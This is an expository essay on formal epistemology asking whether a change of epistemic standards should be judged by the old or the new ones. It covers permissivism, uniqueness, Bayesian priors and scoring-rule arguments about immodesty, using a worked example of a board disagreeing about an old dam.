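# Whether a switch of epistemic standards must be judged by the old or the new standards

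## What a switch of epistemic standards is

A person's epistemic standards are what they count as evidence and how heavily they weigh it in forming beliefs. People sometimes change these standards. A historian who used to dismiss oral testimony may come to rely on it, and a doctor who trusted bedside experience may come to trust only controlled trials. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, disagree about how to assess such a change, because it often looks like a mistake by the old standards and an improvement by the new ones.

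Suppose Ruth and Owen sit on the board of a company that owns an old earth dam. They have read the same file, which contains the record of similar dams, very few of which have failed, and a report in which an engineer argues from the soil under the foundation that this one will probably fail within fifty years. Ruth's credence that it will (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) is 0.02, and Owen's is 0.40. They have told each other all their reasons and still disagree. Then, over some weeks, Ruth comes to weigh engineers' arguments as Owen does. Her credence is now 0.40, although nobody has inspected the dam in the meantime and Owen has told her nothing new.

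### Standards and priors

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, describes a set of standards as "a function from bodies of evidence to doxastic states", where a doxastic state is an attitude such as belief, suspended judgment or a credence of 0.78. Given the dam file, Ruth's original function returns 0.02 and Owen's returns 0.40. Schoenfield also requires that the holder take the function to lead towards truth. Someone who reads horoscopes for fun does not have astrology among their standards in this sense, because they don't expect it to make them confident of truths and doubtful of falsehoods.

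An evidential norm is one rule in such a function, about what counts as evidence or how much weight it gets. Ruth began with the norm "trust base rates over theoretical arguments", where a base rate is how often things of a given kind have happened. Owen gives a good theoretical argument much more weight than this norm allows.

Bayesians, who model rational belief with probabilities, can represent a whole set of standards as a prior, meaning the credences a person would have before any evidence. Nobody has ever been without evidence, so Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, call it a "hypothetical prior". It records how the person would respond to any possible evidence. On this picture, evidence supports a claim for a given person when their prior credence in the claim given the evidence is higher than their prior credence in the claim alone.

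To keep the numbers few, treat the record of similar dams as background and let the engineer's report be the only evidence. Ruth's original prior and Owen's might then look like this:

| Possibility | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Dam fails, engineer writes the report | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Dam holds, engineer writes the report | 0.2450 | 0.0075 |
| Dam fails, no such report | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Dam holds, no such report | 0.7450 | 0.9825 |

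Without the report, Ruth and Owen would both have a credence of 0.01 that the dam will fail. Both also think that a dam that is going to fail has an even chance of getting a report like this one. But Ruth thinks that about a quarter of sound dams would get an alarming report too, while Owen thinks that fewer than one in a hundred would. Each person's credence in failure given the report is the first row divided by the sum of the first two rows, which is 0.005/0.25, or 0.02, for Ruth and 0.005/0.0125, or 0.40, for Owen. No one has kept count of alarming reports about sound dams, so they can't tell from the file which of those two figures to use.

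The laws of probability don't settle it either, since both columns obey them. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that if priors only have to obey those laws, and the evidence doesn't logically prove or refute the claim, then for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some prior gives the claim that probability on the same evidence.

### Updating and switching

The usual Bayesian rule for changing one's mind is conditionalization. As Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, states it, a person who gets evidence E should move to the credences they previously had conditional on E:

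new credence in A = old credence in (A and E) / old credence in E

Suppose that before Ruth changes her mind, divers find seepage at the foot of the dam, and that she and Owen both think seepage is four times as probable if the dam will fail as if it won't. Ruth's odds on failure rise from 1:49 to 4:49, a credence of about 0.075. Owen's rise from 2:3 to 8:3, a credence of about 0.73. Both have learned something and changed their credences without changing their priors.

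Ruth instead replaces the 0.2450 in her column with Owen's 0.0075 and adjusts the bottom row to match. Her credence that the dam will fail rises from 0.02 to 0.40, although her evidence stays the same. To make the same change by conditionalization, she would have needed evidence about 33 times as probable if the dam will fail as if it will hold.

Not every change of credence without new evidence is a switch of standards. Ruth might have made a mistake in a division. Meacham observes that people who have updated wrongly carry the mistake forward if they just conditionalize their latest credences on further evidence. This is one motive for an alternative rule, which Meacham calls ur-prior conditionalization. Under it, a person's credences at any time should equal their ur-prior (another name for the hypothetical prior, on one reading of it) conditional on all the evidence they have at that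 time. Someone who follows this rule and discovers a mistake recalculates from the ur-prior, which changes their credence but not their standards.

Under the same rule, a real switch is a change of ur-prior. Ruth satisfies the formula with one ur-prior before her change and with another afterwards. If she did anything wrong, it was trading the first for the second, and the formula alone doesn't cover such trades.

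One can sometimes, however, redescribe a switch as ordinary learning by enlarging the set of possibilities, for instance by adding the proposition "Ruth will come to reason like Owen" and treating the switch as her discovery that it is true. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) extends a result by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell on when this is possible. It is possible if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects the prior to the set of possible later credences. Roughly, the principle requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences one might hold later, each weighted by how probable one now thinks it. Suppose Ruth, at 0.02, had given herself a one-in-twenty chance of ending up at 0.40 and had otherwise expected to fall to 0. The average is 0.02, so a model can treat her change as learning. If she had been certain all along that she would end up at 0.40,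 the average would be 0.40, not 0.02, and no such model would exist. The hard cases for the question of old and new standards are like this second one, in that a person can see the switch coming and still does not regard it as information about the dam.

### Truth against error

A person can also change how they weigh believing truths against avoiding errors. William James argued in an 1896 lecture that these are separate aims. A person could miss no truth by believing everything or avoid all error by believing nothing, so anyone in between has struck some balance.

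Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, turns the balance into a formula. Let a true belief be worth a gain R and let a false belief cost a loss W, while having no belief on the matter scores 0. If a person's credence in a claim is c, the score they can expect from believing it is

R × c − W × (1 − c).

Believing beats not believing when this is above 0, which means when R × c is greater than W × (1 − c). Gather the terms in c, and the condition becomes

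c > W / (R + W).

With a credence of 0.7 and R = W = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the expected score of believing is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the person should believe the claim. If W rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the expected score falls to 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, so the person does better to suspend judgment. The evidence and the credence have not changed. Easwaran stipulates that R is never larger than W, since otherwise believing either a claim or its negation would always have a higher expected score than suspending judgment.

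In Ruth's case too, one sort of change can occur without the other. Her credence that the dam will hold is 0.98 before her switch and 0.60 afterwards. If R and W are both 1, she believes that it will hold both before and after the switch, because both credences are above 0.5. If W is 9 instead, she believes it before and suspends judgment after. So whether the same change of prior alters what she believes outright depends on how much she minds being wrong.

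If Horowitz's argument in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* is right, Ruth could not have moved from 0.02 to 0.40 just by growing less afraid of error, and must have started reading the report differently. Thomas Kelly has suggested something like the opposite view, that such attitudes can affect credence itself. In a case Horowitz adapts from him, two people share their evidence about an election, and the one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 in a Democratic win, while the one who cares more about avoiding error has 0.6. This sounds plausible, much as fries can be the right order for a diner who likes salt and ice cream for one who likes sugar. But Horowitz argues that the analogy fails on the standard way of scoring credences for accuracy. The usual scoring rules are "strictly proper", meaning that a person with coherent credences always expects those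 very credences to score best. Such rules can differ in how they reward boldness and caution, but none of them gives the person a reason to move from 0.7 to 0.6. Horowitz also discusses locating James's two aims in the prior, but then a change of aims would just be a change of prior.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any claim. If it is true, at least one of Ruth and Owen was irrational from the start. Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness. Smith (2023) explains in *Permissivism* that a single case with two rational responses is enough to make permissivism true, so a permissivist can still say that everyone who knows a coin to be fair must give heads a credence of 0.5. A permissivist can also reject some priors. Titelbaum and Kopec quote an example from Patrick Suppes about a man who has bought grapes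 at a shop fifteen times and never had a rotten one. Suppes would call it unreasonable for this man, knowing nothing else, to give the next bunch a probability of 2/3 of being rotten, but he declines to say which probability would be best.

Permissivism has an interpersonal form, on which different people may rationally differ on the same evidence, and an intrapersonal form, on which a single person may have several rational options. The distinction matters for switching because interpersonal permissivism might make 0.02 rational for Ruth and 0.40 rational for Owen without permitting Ruth to move to 0.40. Titelbaum and Kopec describe Bayesians who hold that there are many rational priors but that each person is bound by the one they have. They add that some philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Brian Hedden, have begun to ask what could bind a person to the standards of their earlier self.

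### Undergoing, keeping and rating a switch

Asking whether a switch "must be judged" by the old or the new standards conflates three questions that may have different answers.

One question is whether to undergo the switch. Ruth faces it while she is still at 0.02, if she can see the change coming and could stop it. Schoenfield discusses a pill that would change a person's standards of reasoning, and argues that anyone who cares about the truth on the question at hand would refuse it, because they don't now expect the later standards to lead to the truth as reliably as their present ones. At this point Ruth has only her old standards to decide with, so they seem the natural ones to judge the switch by. It doesn't follow that the switch must still be judged by them once she has changed.

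Another question is whether Ruth should keep the new standards once she has them. At 0.40, she remembers that she would have turned the pill down. Does that give her a reason to go back? Richard Feldman, whom Titelbaum and Kopec quote, holds that once people see that there are alternative starting points, they need a reason to prefer one of them. Titelbaum and Kopec offer the permissivist two replies. The first is that people may have reasons for their standards that are not evidence, such as their goals. The second is that they may need no reason, because standards are the point of view from which a person weighs reasons. The second reply would have defended Ruth's old standards against Owen's challenge, but it seems to defend her new standards against her old ones just as well.

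The remaining question is how an onlooker should rate the change. A third member of the board has standards that may match Ruth's old ones, her new ones or neither, and does not have to decide what Ruth should do. The onlooker also has to choose whether to rate Ruth's rationality or her closeness to the truth. Schoenfield describes an atheist, Sally, who thinks her own standards are more likely than a theist's to lead to the truth, but grants that the theist's may be just as rational. By the same reasoning, a colleague whose probability for the dam is still 0.02 could say that Ruth is no less rational than before but has moved away from the truth.

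## Why each set of standards endorses itself

Once Ruth is at 0.40, she would make the same criticism of her colleague at 0.02, who by her lights is further from the truth. This can happen without either of them being vain or stubborn, because a person judging which credence will come closest to the truth can estimate this only with their own probabilities. On the usual ways of measuring closeness to the truth, the estimate always favours the credence they already hold. Standards endorse themselves in the sense that someone who uses them to compare all the available standards will rank them highest.

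### Scoring a credence

Suppose the board could look fifty years ahead and score each member's credence against what the dam did. The ideal credence in failure would be 1 if the dam fails and 0 if it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines the quadratic score as the squared distance between a credence and the ideal. A credence of q in failure loses (1 − q)² if the dam fails and q² if it holds. The Brier score adds up these losses over all the claims a person has credences in, so for a single claim it equals the quadratic score.

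If the dam fails, Ruth's old credence of 0.02 will have lost 0.9604 and her new one 0.36. If it holds, the losses are 0.0004 and 0.16. She doesn't know which will happen, so the best she can do is work out an expected loss, which is the average of the two possible losses, weighted by how probable she thinks each outcome is. (The lower the expected loss, the higher the expected accuracy.) For someone whose credence in failure is p, the expected loss of a credence q is

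p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², and adding and subtracting p² turns it into

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The p(1 − p) term is the loss a person expects from their own credence, p. It doesn't depend on q, and they can't expect a lower loss without learning something. The (p − q)² term is the extra loss they expect from holding q instead of p. It is 0 only when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p, so they expect every other credence to do worse than their own.

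This makes the score strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that such scores encourage forecasters to be careful and honest, since forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probabilities they believe.

### The verdicts on Ruth's switch

With Ruth's two credences in the formula, the expected losses are:

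| Ruth's credence when she judges | Expected loss of 0.02 | Expected loss of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.1640 |
| 0.40 | 0.3844 | 0.2400 |

Before the switch, Ruth expects it to increase her inaccuracy by 0.1640 − 0.0196 = 0.1444. After it, she expects switching back to increase her inaccuracy by the same amount, 0.3844 − 0.2400 = 0.1444. Whichever of the two sets of standards she holds, she expects to be less accurate if she switches to the other. The top row gives the arithmetic behind Schoenfield's claim that someone who cares about the truth would refuse the belief pill.

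Ruth expected a smaller loss when she held the old standards (0.0196) than when she held the new ones (0.2400). This doesn't show that the old standards were more accurate, because she calculated the two figures with different credences. A low expected loss only reflects confidence, so someone who is certain that the dam will hold expects to lose nothing.

*The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020) adapts a theorem from the economist Reinhard Selten to prove that, apart from changes of scale and starting point, the Brier score is the only score on which switching and switching back add the same expected loss for every pair of coherent credences. On the logarithmic score, the best-known alternative, a credence of q loses −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. Ruth at 0.02 then expects the switch to add about 0.42 to her loss, while Ruth at 0.40 expects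 the return to add about 0.90. The two figures differ because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a low credence in a claim that turns out to be true. If the dam fails, a credence of 0.02 loses about 3.9 and a credence of 0.40 only about 0.9, and at 0.40 Ruth takes that possibility seriously.

If the tie were broken in favour of the standpoint with the larger expected loss, the answer would depend on the choice of score. Another strictly proper score gives a penalty of 2q³ when the claim is false and 1 − 3q² + 2q³ when it is true. On this score, the expected loss is about 0.118 for switching and about 0.064 for returning, so the imbalance now favours the old standards. On all three scores, though, Ruth prefers the credence she already has, whether it is 0.02 or 0.40.

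Strict propriety matters more. Suppose the board scored credences by plain distance from the ideal, without squaring. At 0.40, Ruth would expect to lose 0.48 by staying where she is and only 0.404 by going back to 0.02. She would then prefer the old credence to the new one from both standpoints, and there would be no deadlock. But 0.02 would not be her best option either, because under this score anyone whose credence is below 0.5 minimises expected loss by moving to 0. Ruth would therefore have to become certain that the dam will hold, even though she thinks her evidence leaves room for doubt.

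Philosophers have tried to give a more principled argument that a measure of accuracy must be strictly proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one by the philosopher James Joyce. If a measure is not strictly proper, then someone with a certain coherent set of credences will expect a different set to be at least as accurate. That person could rationally switch to the other set, so the original credences can't be the only rational response to any evidence. But Joyce holds that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. A permissivist who thinks evidence almost never allows only one rational response has an obvious reason to reject Joyce's last premise. Pérez Carballo's *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* describes the usual defence of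 strict propriety as starting from the weaker premise that any coherent set of credences can sometimes be rational.

### From a credence to a whole set of standards

So far Ruth has been comparing two numbers. Her standards also determine what she would have thought if the engineer had written no report, so they give her a policy for responding to evidence. A theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extends the result to such policies. It assumes a strictly proper score and a person who will learn which one of several exclusive possibilities is true. The policies with the highest expected accuracy, calculated from the person's prior, are then exactly those that conditionalize that prior.

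The priors in the earlier table illustrate this. Ruth originally planned to go to 0.02 if there was an alarming report and to about 0.0067 if there wasn't. Owen planned to go to 0.40 or to about 0.0051. On Ruth's prior, the expected Brier loss is about 0.0099 for her plan and 0.0460 for Owen's. On Owen's prior, it is about 0.0080 for his plan and 0.0098 for hers. Before the report existed, each would therefore have picked their own plan. The gaps are no longer equal, even on the Brier score, because Ruth thought there was a one-in-four chance of an alarming report, which she expected Owen to misread, while Owen thought the chance was about one in eighty.

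People can still think that somebody else's credence is better than theirs, provided they don't know what it is. In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (2023), Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield distinguish credences specified by a number from credences specified by a description. Ruth, whose credence is 0.02, expects a credence of 0.40 to do worse than her own. But she can expect "whatever I would think after a proper inspection" to do better, because she doesn't know which number that is and assumes that it will depend on the state of the dam. The deadlock arises when she knows which credence she would switch to and doesn't think that it depends on the state of the dam.

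### Lewis and Elga on immodesty

The idea is older than the literature on scoring credences. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis imagined someone looking for an inductive method to trust, which is in effect a set of standards for credences. This person wants the most accurate method but can't identify it directly, so they have to choose the one with the highest estimated accuracy. But they already need a method to make that estimate. Lewis compared them to a shopper choosing among consumer magazines that each publish rankings of the consumer magazines. The shopper has to trust one of the magazines before they can use its rankings to decide which to trust.

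Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He argued that it would be unreasonable to adopt a method that isn't immodest. If you trust a method whose estimates favor a rival, you should switch to that rival. If the rival isn't immodest either, you should keep switching until you reach a method that is. Immodesty is therefore necessary for what Lewis called stable trust.

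Lewis did not think immodesty was sufficient, because it is "too easy to come by." He borrowed an example from Stephen Barker, in which a fortune-teller, asked whether crystal-gazing is reliable, looks into the crystal ball and sees the answer "Yes".

Still, he wondered whether it might help in choosing among the methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied, which differ only in their caution. If there are k kinds of thing, and a person has examined s things of which n were of a certain kind, a Carnap method gives the next thing a probability of

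(n + λ/k) / (s + λ)

of being of that kind, where a higher λ means slower learning. Say engineers have examined one dam of a new design and found it sound. With two kinds, sound and unsound, λ = 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next one is sound, while λ = 0 gives a probability of 1.

Using a measure of accuracy taken from Carnap, Lewis proved that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample. When the sample is empty or all of one kind, that method is λ = 0, which gives certainty after a single case. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure for this bad result. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), he reported a repair by Stephen Spielman, who excluded from the estimate any accuracy or error in circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence, so immodesty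 no longer selects among them.

Adam Elga's *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) reaches a similar requirement without measuring accuracy. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow the advice of *Smart Shopper*, which tells them to buy only toaster Y. Readers can't follow both recommendations. Elga, adapting an argument by Hartry Field, applies this to inductive methods. Suppose a method prescribes one state of belief after you see lightning and then a rainbow, but also prescribes switching to a rival method once you have seen the lightning. If the rival prescribes a different state of belief after the rainbow, you can't follow both of the first method's instructions. Elga concludes that, to be consistent, any fundamental policy, rule or method must be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness".

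Elga's argument applies only to fundamental methods, which are those that no other method governs or evaluates. Ruth's norm "trust base rates over theoretical arguments" may not be fundamental. If she holds it because she thinks base rates have the better record of prediction, then it depends on a deeper rule about track records, and that rule could consistently require her to drop the norm. In that case, Elga's argument would not show that her old standards reject the switch.

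### Standards that do not endorse themselves

Some standards fail Elga's test. His example is conciliatory views of disagreement, which say that you should always move at least a little toward the opinion of a respected adviser who disagrees with you. Brian Weatherson raises the problem for one such view, which gives a friend's opinion the same weight as your own. He points out that some of his equally well-informed friends reject the view itself. If Ruth held a view like this and Owen, whom she respects, thought that people should stand firm when others disagree, her own rule would require her to start giving it up. Elga argues that becoming merely unsure of the rule wouldn't solve her problem, because even a partial change of mind would change how she responds to later disagreements. His remedy is to exempt the rule from itself. He argues that this isn't special pleading, because every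 fundamental rule needs the same exemption, whatever its subject. Without the exemption, someone can see a switch of standards as an improvement before making it as well as afterwards.

Incoherent credences are another exception. If Ruth had a credence of 0.02 that the dam will fail and 0.90 that it will hold, her credences would not add up to 1. Her Brier penalty, summed over both credences, would be 1.7704 if the dam fails and 0.0104 if it holds. Credences of 0.06 and 0.94 would reduce the penalty in both cases, to 1.7672 and 0.0072. She can see this whatever she thinks of the engineer, so no one's standards need prevent her from making the correction.

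Imprecise credences are a more common exception, perhaps the normal case. In her part of a dialogue with Horowitz and colleagues, Schoenfield argues that every human being has credences too vague for a single number to represent. Philosophers often represent such a person with a set of probability functions, so that their attitude to a claim might be the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7. Schoenfield cites results showing that, on plausible measures of accuracy, a person in an imprecise state will always expect some other state to be no less accurate. So they have no accuracy-based reason to keep their current credences, even if their evidence doesn't change. Teddy Seidenfeld and Jason Konek have described measures on which imprecise states do recommend themselves, though Schoenfield thinks these measures have other undesirable consequences.

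How much this weakens the deadlock depends on how wide the range is. If Ruth's initial attitude were the range from 0.02 to 0.40, 0.02 would have higher expected accuracy than 0.40 according to some functions in her set and lower according to others, so her standards would not settle which is better. If it were the range from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.40 would have much lower expected accuracy than, say, 0.03 according to every function in the set. She might then have no accuracy-based reason to stay exactly where she is, but she would have one to refuse a jump to 0.40.

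Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, defends modesty outright for people of limited ability who work in groups. He imagines a permanent jury of 99 members with incompatible standards, who all see the same evidence and vote without discussing it. Each juror knows that every juror is right 90 per cent of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that the jurors' errors are independent, the majority is then right about 99.99 per cent of the time. After voting, a juror could work out the verdict before hearing it by applying all 99 sets of standards to the evidence, but at five minutes each this would take 495 minutes. If the juror gave up their own standards instead, the jury would become less reliable. Daoust concludes that the juror may reasonably keep standards they know are worse than others available to them.

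He contrasts this with a man alone on a desert island, who can choose between a method that is 99 per cent reliable and takes a week and one that is 90 per cent reliable and takes ten seconds. No one will announce a verdict to him later, so he is under more pressure to use the slow method. Daoust restricts his conclusion to people with limited capacities and says that ideal reasoners may still have to be immodest. He also counts people as having a standard if they rely on it to assess evidence, even if they don't fully support it.

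The case doesn't conflict with Elga's argument, since a juror's personal way of weighing testimony need not be fundamental. The juror may also have a broader policy, "use my own judgment until the verdict comes in and then defer to it", which they can rate as highly as any available. The case also doesn't make a switch like Ruth's look better beforehand. If the board works like Daoust's jury, Ruth may think its majority is more reliable than she is and defer to it about the dam. But the jury does well because its members make their errors independently, and if Ruth adopted Owen's standards, she and Owen would tend to make the same errors.

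### What self-endorsement is worth as evidence

Ruth learns nothing about whether her standards are any good when she finds that they come out best by her own estimate. On a strictly proper score, she would have found the same with any other coherent prior, including Owen's or a foolish one. A board member who became 99 per cent sure of failure after a bad dream would expect a loss of only 0.0099 from that credence and a far larger loss from a credence of 0.02 or 0.40. *How permissive is rationality?* (2021) likens immodesty to arrogance, which may be excusable in someone competent, but immodesty in bad credences is just another vice.

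A person also can't use expected accuracy to sort reasonable rivals from unreasonable ones. The same essay discusses an example of Horowitz's in which the rational credences in some claim run from 0.6 to 0.8. Someone at 0.8 expects an extra Brier loss of 0.0001 from the irrational credence 0.81 and 0.01 from the rational credence 0.7, because the calculation ranks credences by how close they are to one's own. For the same reason, when Ruth, at 0.02, finds that 0.40 has a high expected loss, she has found no fault in Owen's standards beyond what she already assumed. Critics who call such appeals circular start from this point.

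## The view that one set of standards is correct

If uniqueness is true, there is one correct set of standards, the function that always returns the rational response, and someone can judge a switch by it even if neither side holds it. A change towards that function makes a person more rational and a change away from it makes them less so, whichever standards they held first. If the dam file supports a credence of 0.38, Ruth improved when she went from 0.02 to 0.40. If it supports 0.10, she was wrong before and is now further off. (With whole sets of standards, "towards" is harder to define, because a switch can correct a person's response to one body of evidence and spoil their response to another.)

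A defender of uniqueness also has to explain how Ruth and Owen could disagree while both seeming reasonable. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* lists the usual replies. Perhaps the two have different evidence. Perhaps the file supports only an imprecise attitude, such as the whole range from 0.02 to 0.40, in which case Ruth replaced one overly precise credence with another. Or perhaps one of them has reasoned badly. Defenders of uniqueness can add that a person can fall short of perfect rationality without deserving blame.

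### White's arguments

The current debate began with Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), and Horowitz and colleagues count more than 80 papers on permissivism since then. White's central argument is about the link between rationality and truth. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Suppose some evidence makes it rational to believe a claim and equally rational to believe its negation, and a thinker knows this.
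2. The thinker then can't take the rationality of a belief as a reason to expect it to be true, because the opposite belief is just as rational.
3. But people weigh evidence in order to find the truth, so the fact that a belief is a rational response to the evidence must be some reason to expect it to be true.
4. So there is no such evidence.

If half of a group of perfectly rational people believe the claim and the other half believe its negation, half of them are right whether or not the claim is true. Someone who knew only that they belonged to this group could not tell which half they were in.

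An obvious reply is that each thinker has standards by which the evidence favours one side. White applies the same argument to the standards themselves, asking what reason a thinker has to suppose that their own standards are the ones that lead to the truth if the rival standards are equally rational. Schoenfield answers that defenders of uniqueness have no independent justification for their standards either.

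The argument depends on the thinker knowing that the opposite belief is rational, so it doesn't apply to a permissivist who holds that people never know this. It is also weaker against a permissivist who allows only moderate differences. Ruth at 0.02 and Owen at 0.40 both think the dam will probably hold. If every rational credence lies between theirs, learning that a credence is rational still gives some information about the dam.

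White has another argument, which Horowitz and Sinan Dogramaci endorse in their conversation with Schoenfield. People who wonder what to think about a claim are wondering how likely it is given their evidence, and that question seems to have a single answer. A weather forecaster who reported both a 40 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of showers this afternoon would confuse people. So there is only one credence a person should have in the claim, the one that matches the answer.

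A permissivist can accept that each person should give one answer but deny that everyone should give the same one. Ruth's old prior and Owen's prior are both coherent, but they lead to different answers about the dam. The forecaster sounds absurd because one person is giving two answers at once. White can extend this to a single answer for everybody only if there is a single correct prior, which permissivists deny.

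*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* raises another problem for permissivists. If they say that the evidence permits any credence from 0.6 to 0.8, they must explain why 0.8 is rational but a slightly higher credence is not. Permissivists often say that evidence can be too limited to single out one credence, yet this evidence apparently fixes two exact limits. The paper argues that calling the limits vague or unknowable doesn't help, and that the only permissive views that avoid the problem are very implausible.

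But defenders of uniqueness also have to separate one permitted credence from all the others. Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, observes that they generally grant that there may be no explanation of why a credence of 0.232 is rational and 0.233 is not. This is not obviously easier to accept than a permissivist's range of permitted credences whose upper and lower limits are unexplained.

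### Why rational standards are worth having

*Immoderately rational* (Horowitz 2013) opens with an advertisement for a birthday present. Technicians will gently scramble your little brother's brain so that from now on he believes what his evidence supports, and he will keep all the evidence he already has. This switch of standards sounds like a good present, which raises the question of what would be good about it.

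Horowitz argues that philosophers at the two extremes can each explain what is good about rational credences. An extreme permissivist counts any coherent credences as rational. If accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, people with coherent credences expect their own to be more accurate than any others. For any incoherent credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. So the extreme permissivist can say that rational people, and only they, have credences that are best by their own lights. A defender of uniqueness can say that the rational credences have the highest expected accuracy, calculated with the one rational credence function.

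A moderate permissivist, who permits several sets of standards but not every coherent one, needs some good feature that all the permitted credences have and all the others lack. Immodesty is not such a feature, because the board member who became 99 per cent sure of failure after a bad dream has it too. High expected accuracy isn't either, because credences close to a person's own have it, whether or not they are permitted. Horowitz also considers a guaranteed minimum of accuracy. Credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation guarantee a combined Brier penalty of no more than 0.5, and no other pair does. Setting the limit there would permit only that pair, which is uniqueness again. Any looser limit would also permit some incoherent credences.

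Richard Pettigrew defends the moderate in *How permissive is rationality?*, though he leans towards extreme permissivism himself. He points out that the moderate can require credences to have two good features at once. If rational credences must be immodest and must never lose more than 0.72, the permitted credences in a claim are exactly those from 0.4 to 0.6. This separates the rational from the irrational, but such a rule only produces ranges centred on 0.5, so a limit loose enough to permit Ruth's 0.02 would also permit 0.98. The rule therefore works better as a test of priors than of credences that people reach after seeing a lot of evidence.

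Expected accuracy can also support the moderate more than Horowitz allows. Suppose the file permits any credence from 0.02 to 0.40, and a board member has 0.45. On the quadratic score, someone at 0.02 expects an extra loss of 0.1849 from 0.45 and only 0.1444 from 0.40. Someone at 0.40 expects an extra loss of 0.0025 from 0.45 and none from 0.40. Everyone in between also expects 0.40 to do better than 0.45. Pettigrew says that if the permitted set has no gaps and includes its borders, then for any credence outside it there is one inside that every permitted credence function expects to do better. No credence inside the set has this fault, because whoever holds it expects it to do better than any alternative. By this test, Ruth is no more or less rational after switching from 0.02 to 0.40.

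Pettigrew recognizes a weakness in this answer. If the question is what is so good about being rational, it is unclear why anyone should care what the rational credence functions prefer. But the same objection applies to the answer Horowitz gives the defender of uniqueness. Thorstad points out in *Permissive metaepistemology* that Horowitz's answer works for any property that picks out one credence function, so it would make a fortune-teller's coherent credences just as valuable to anyone who shared them.

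Pettigrew's preferred account treats rationality as the absence of flaws. One flaw is to have credences that some alternative beats whatever happens. *Permissivism and the Truth-Connection* also uses this kind of comparison, and not expected accuracy, to explain why a permissivist can value rationality. Pettigrew's other flaw is an unreasonable attitude to risk, which he connects with James's two aims. A bold credence may turn out very accurate or very inaccurate, and people differ in how much of that risk they will take. Let b, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight a person gives to the best case. When choosing a prior, they pick the credence with the highest value of

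b × (best possible score) + (1 − b) × (worst possible score).

Someone who gives the best case no more weight than the worst will choose a prior of 0.5. Someone who gives the best case a weight of b = 0.7 may choose 0.7 or 0.3, which are equally good by that weighting. If b can be at most 0.8, the permitted priors run from 0.2 to 0.8.

This explains what is wrong with the priors outside the moderate's range. It does not explain why b should stop at 0.8, so the question about borders remains. Pettigrew offers only the intuition that some attitudes to risk, like some preferences, are unacceptable. Still, the moderate now seems no worse off than the defender of uniqueness, who has yet to explain why anyone should want the one rational credence function.

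### Trustworthy testimony

Dogramaci and Horowitz argue for this view from what people do when they call each other's beliefs rational or irrational. In the version they give in the conversation with Schoenfield, to call a belief rational is to plan to hold it on the same evidence and to recommend that others do so. Such talk pushes people towards forming beliefs in the same way, which makes it safe to rely on what others tell us. Most of what we know comes from people who can't pass on all their evidence and whose track records we don't have time to check. If they reason as we do, we can adopt their conclusions as if we had seen the evidence ourselves.

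Suppose the dam file ran to 10,000 pages and only one member of the board had read it. If that member reasons as the others would, the others can ask for a probability. If the accepted rules allow both 0.02 and 0.40, they learn much less from the answer, because they don't know how much of it comes from the file and how much from the reader. Dogramaci and Horowitz conclude that recommending two responses to the same evidence would defeat the purpose of the practice, and that uniqueness is part of the best explanation of why we have the practice.

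Thorstad accepts that purpose for the sake of argument and replies that some variety may serve it better. When a community puts all its researchers onto a problem with the same method, each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If they use different methods, a promising programme is less likely to die because of a slow start or an influential critic. The community is also less likely to get stuck if one of the methods turns out to be unreliable. In the long run, then, moderately permissive rules could produce more truths for people to pass on. Thorstad concedes a short-term cost, which is that people may have to find out what standards an informant uses before trusting them. He also rejects a related argument by Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden, who hold that rational people adopt any credence they suppose to be rational for someone with their evidence. Thorstad compares a rescuer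 who can save only one of two drowning men. It is permissible to save either, but it doesn't follow that a moral person must save both. Pettigrew takes up objections from deference too, in *What Is the Value of Rationality?* (2022)

The argument from testimony has a more serious limitation if the aim is to judge a switch. Testimony is easy to use because people share standards, and a board on which everybody reasoned like Owen would have this advantage just as much as one on which everybody reasoned like Ruth. Thorstad makes a similar point by distinguishing accurate beliefs from beliefs that a listener can adopt. Shared standards guarantee only that a listener can adopt the beliefs. So the argument may give Ruth a reason to reason as her colleagues do, but it can't show whether their standards are correct.

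### Schoenfield's challenge

Horowitz asked why a permissivist should value rationality. Schoenfield asked in response why someone who wants to be accurate should care about the single rational credence, if there is one.

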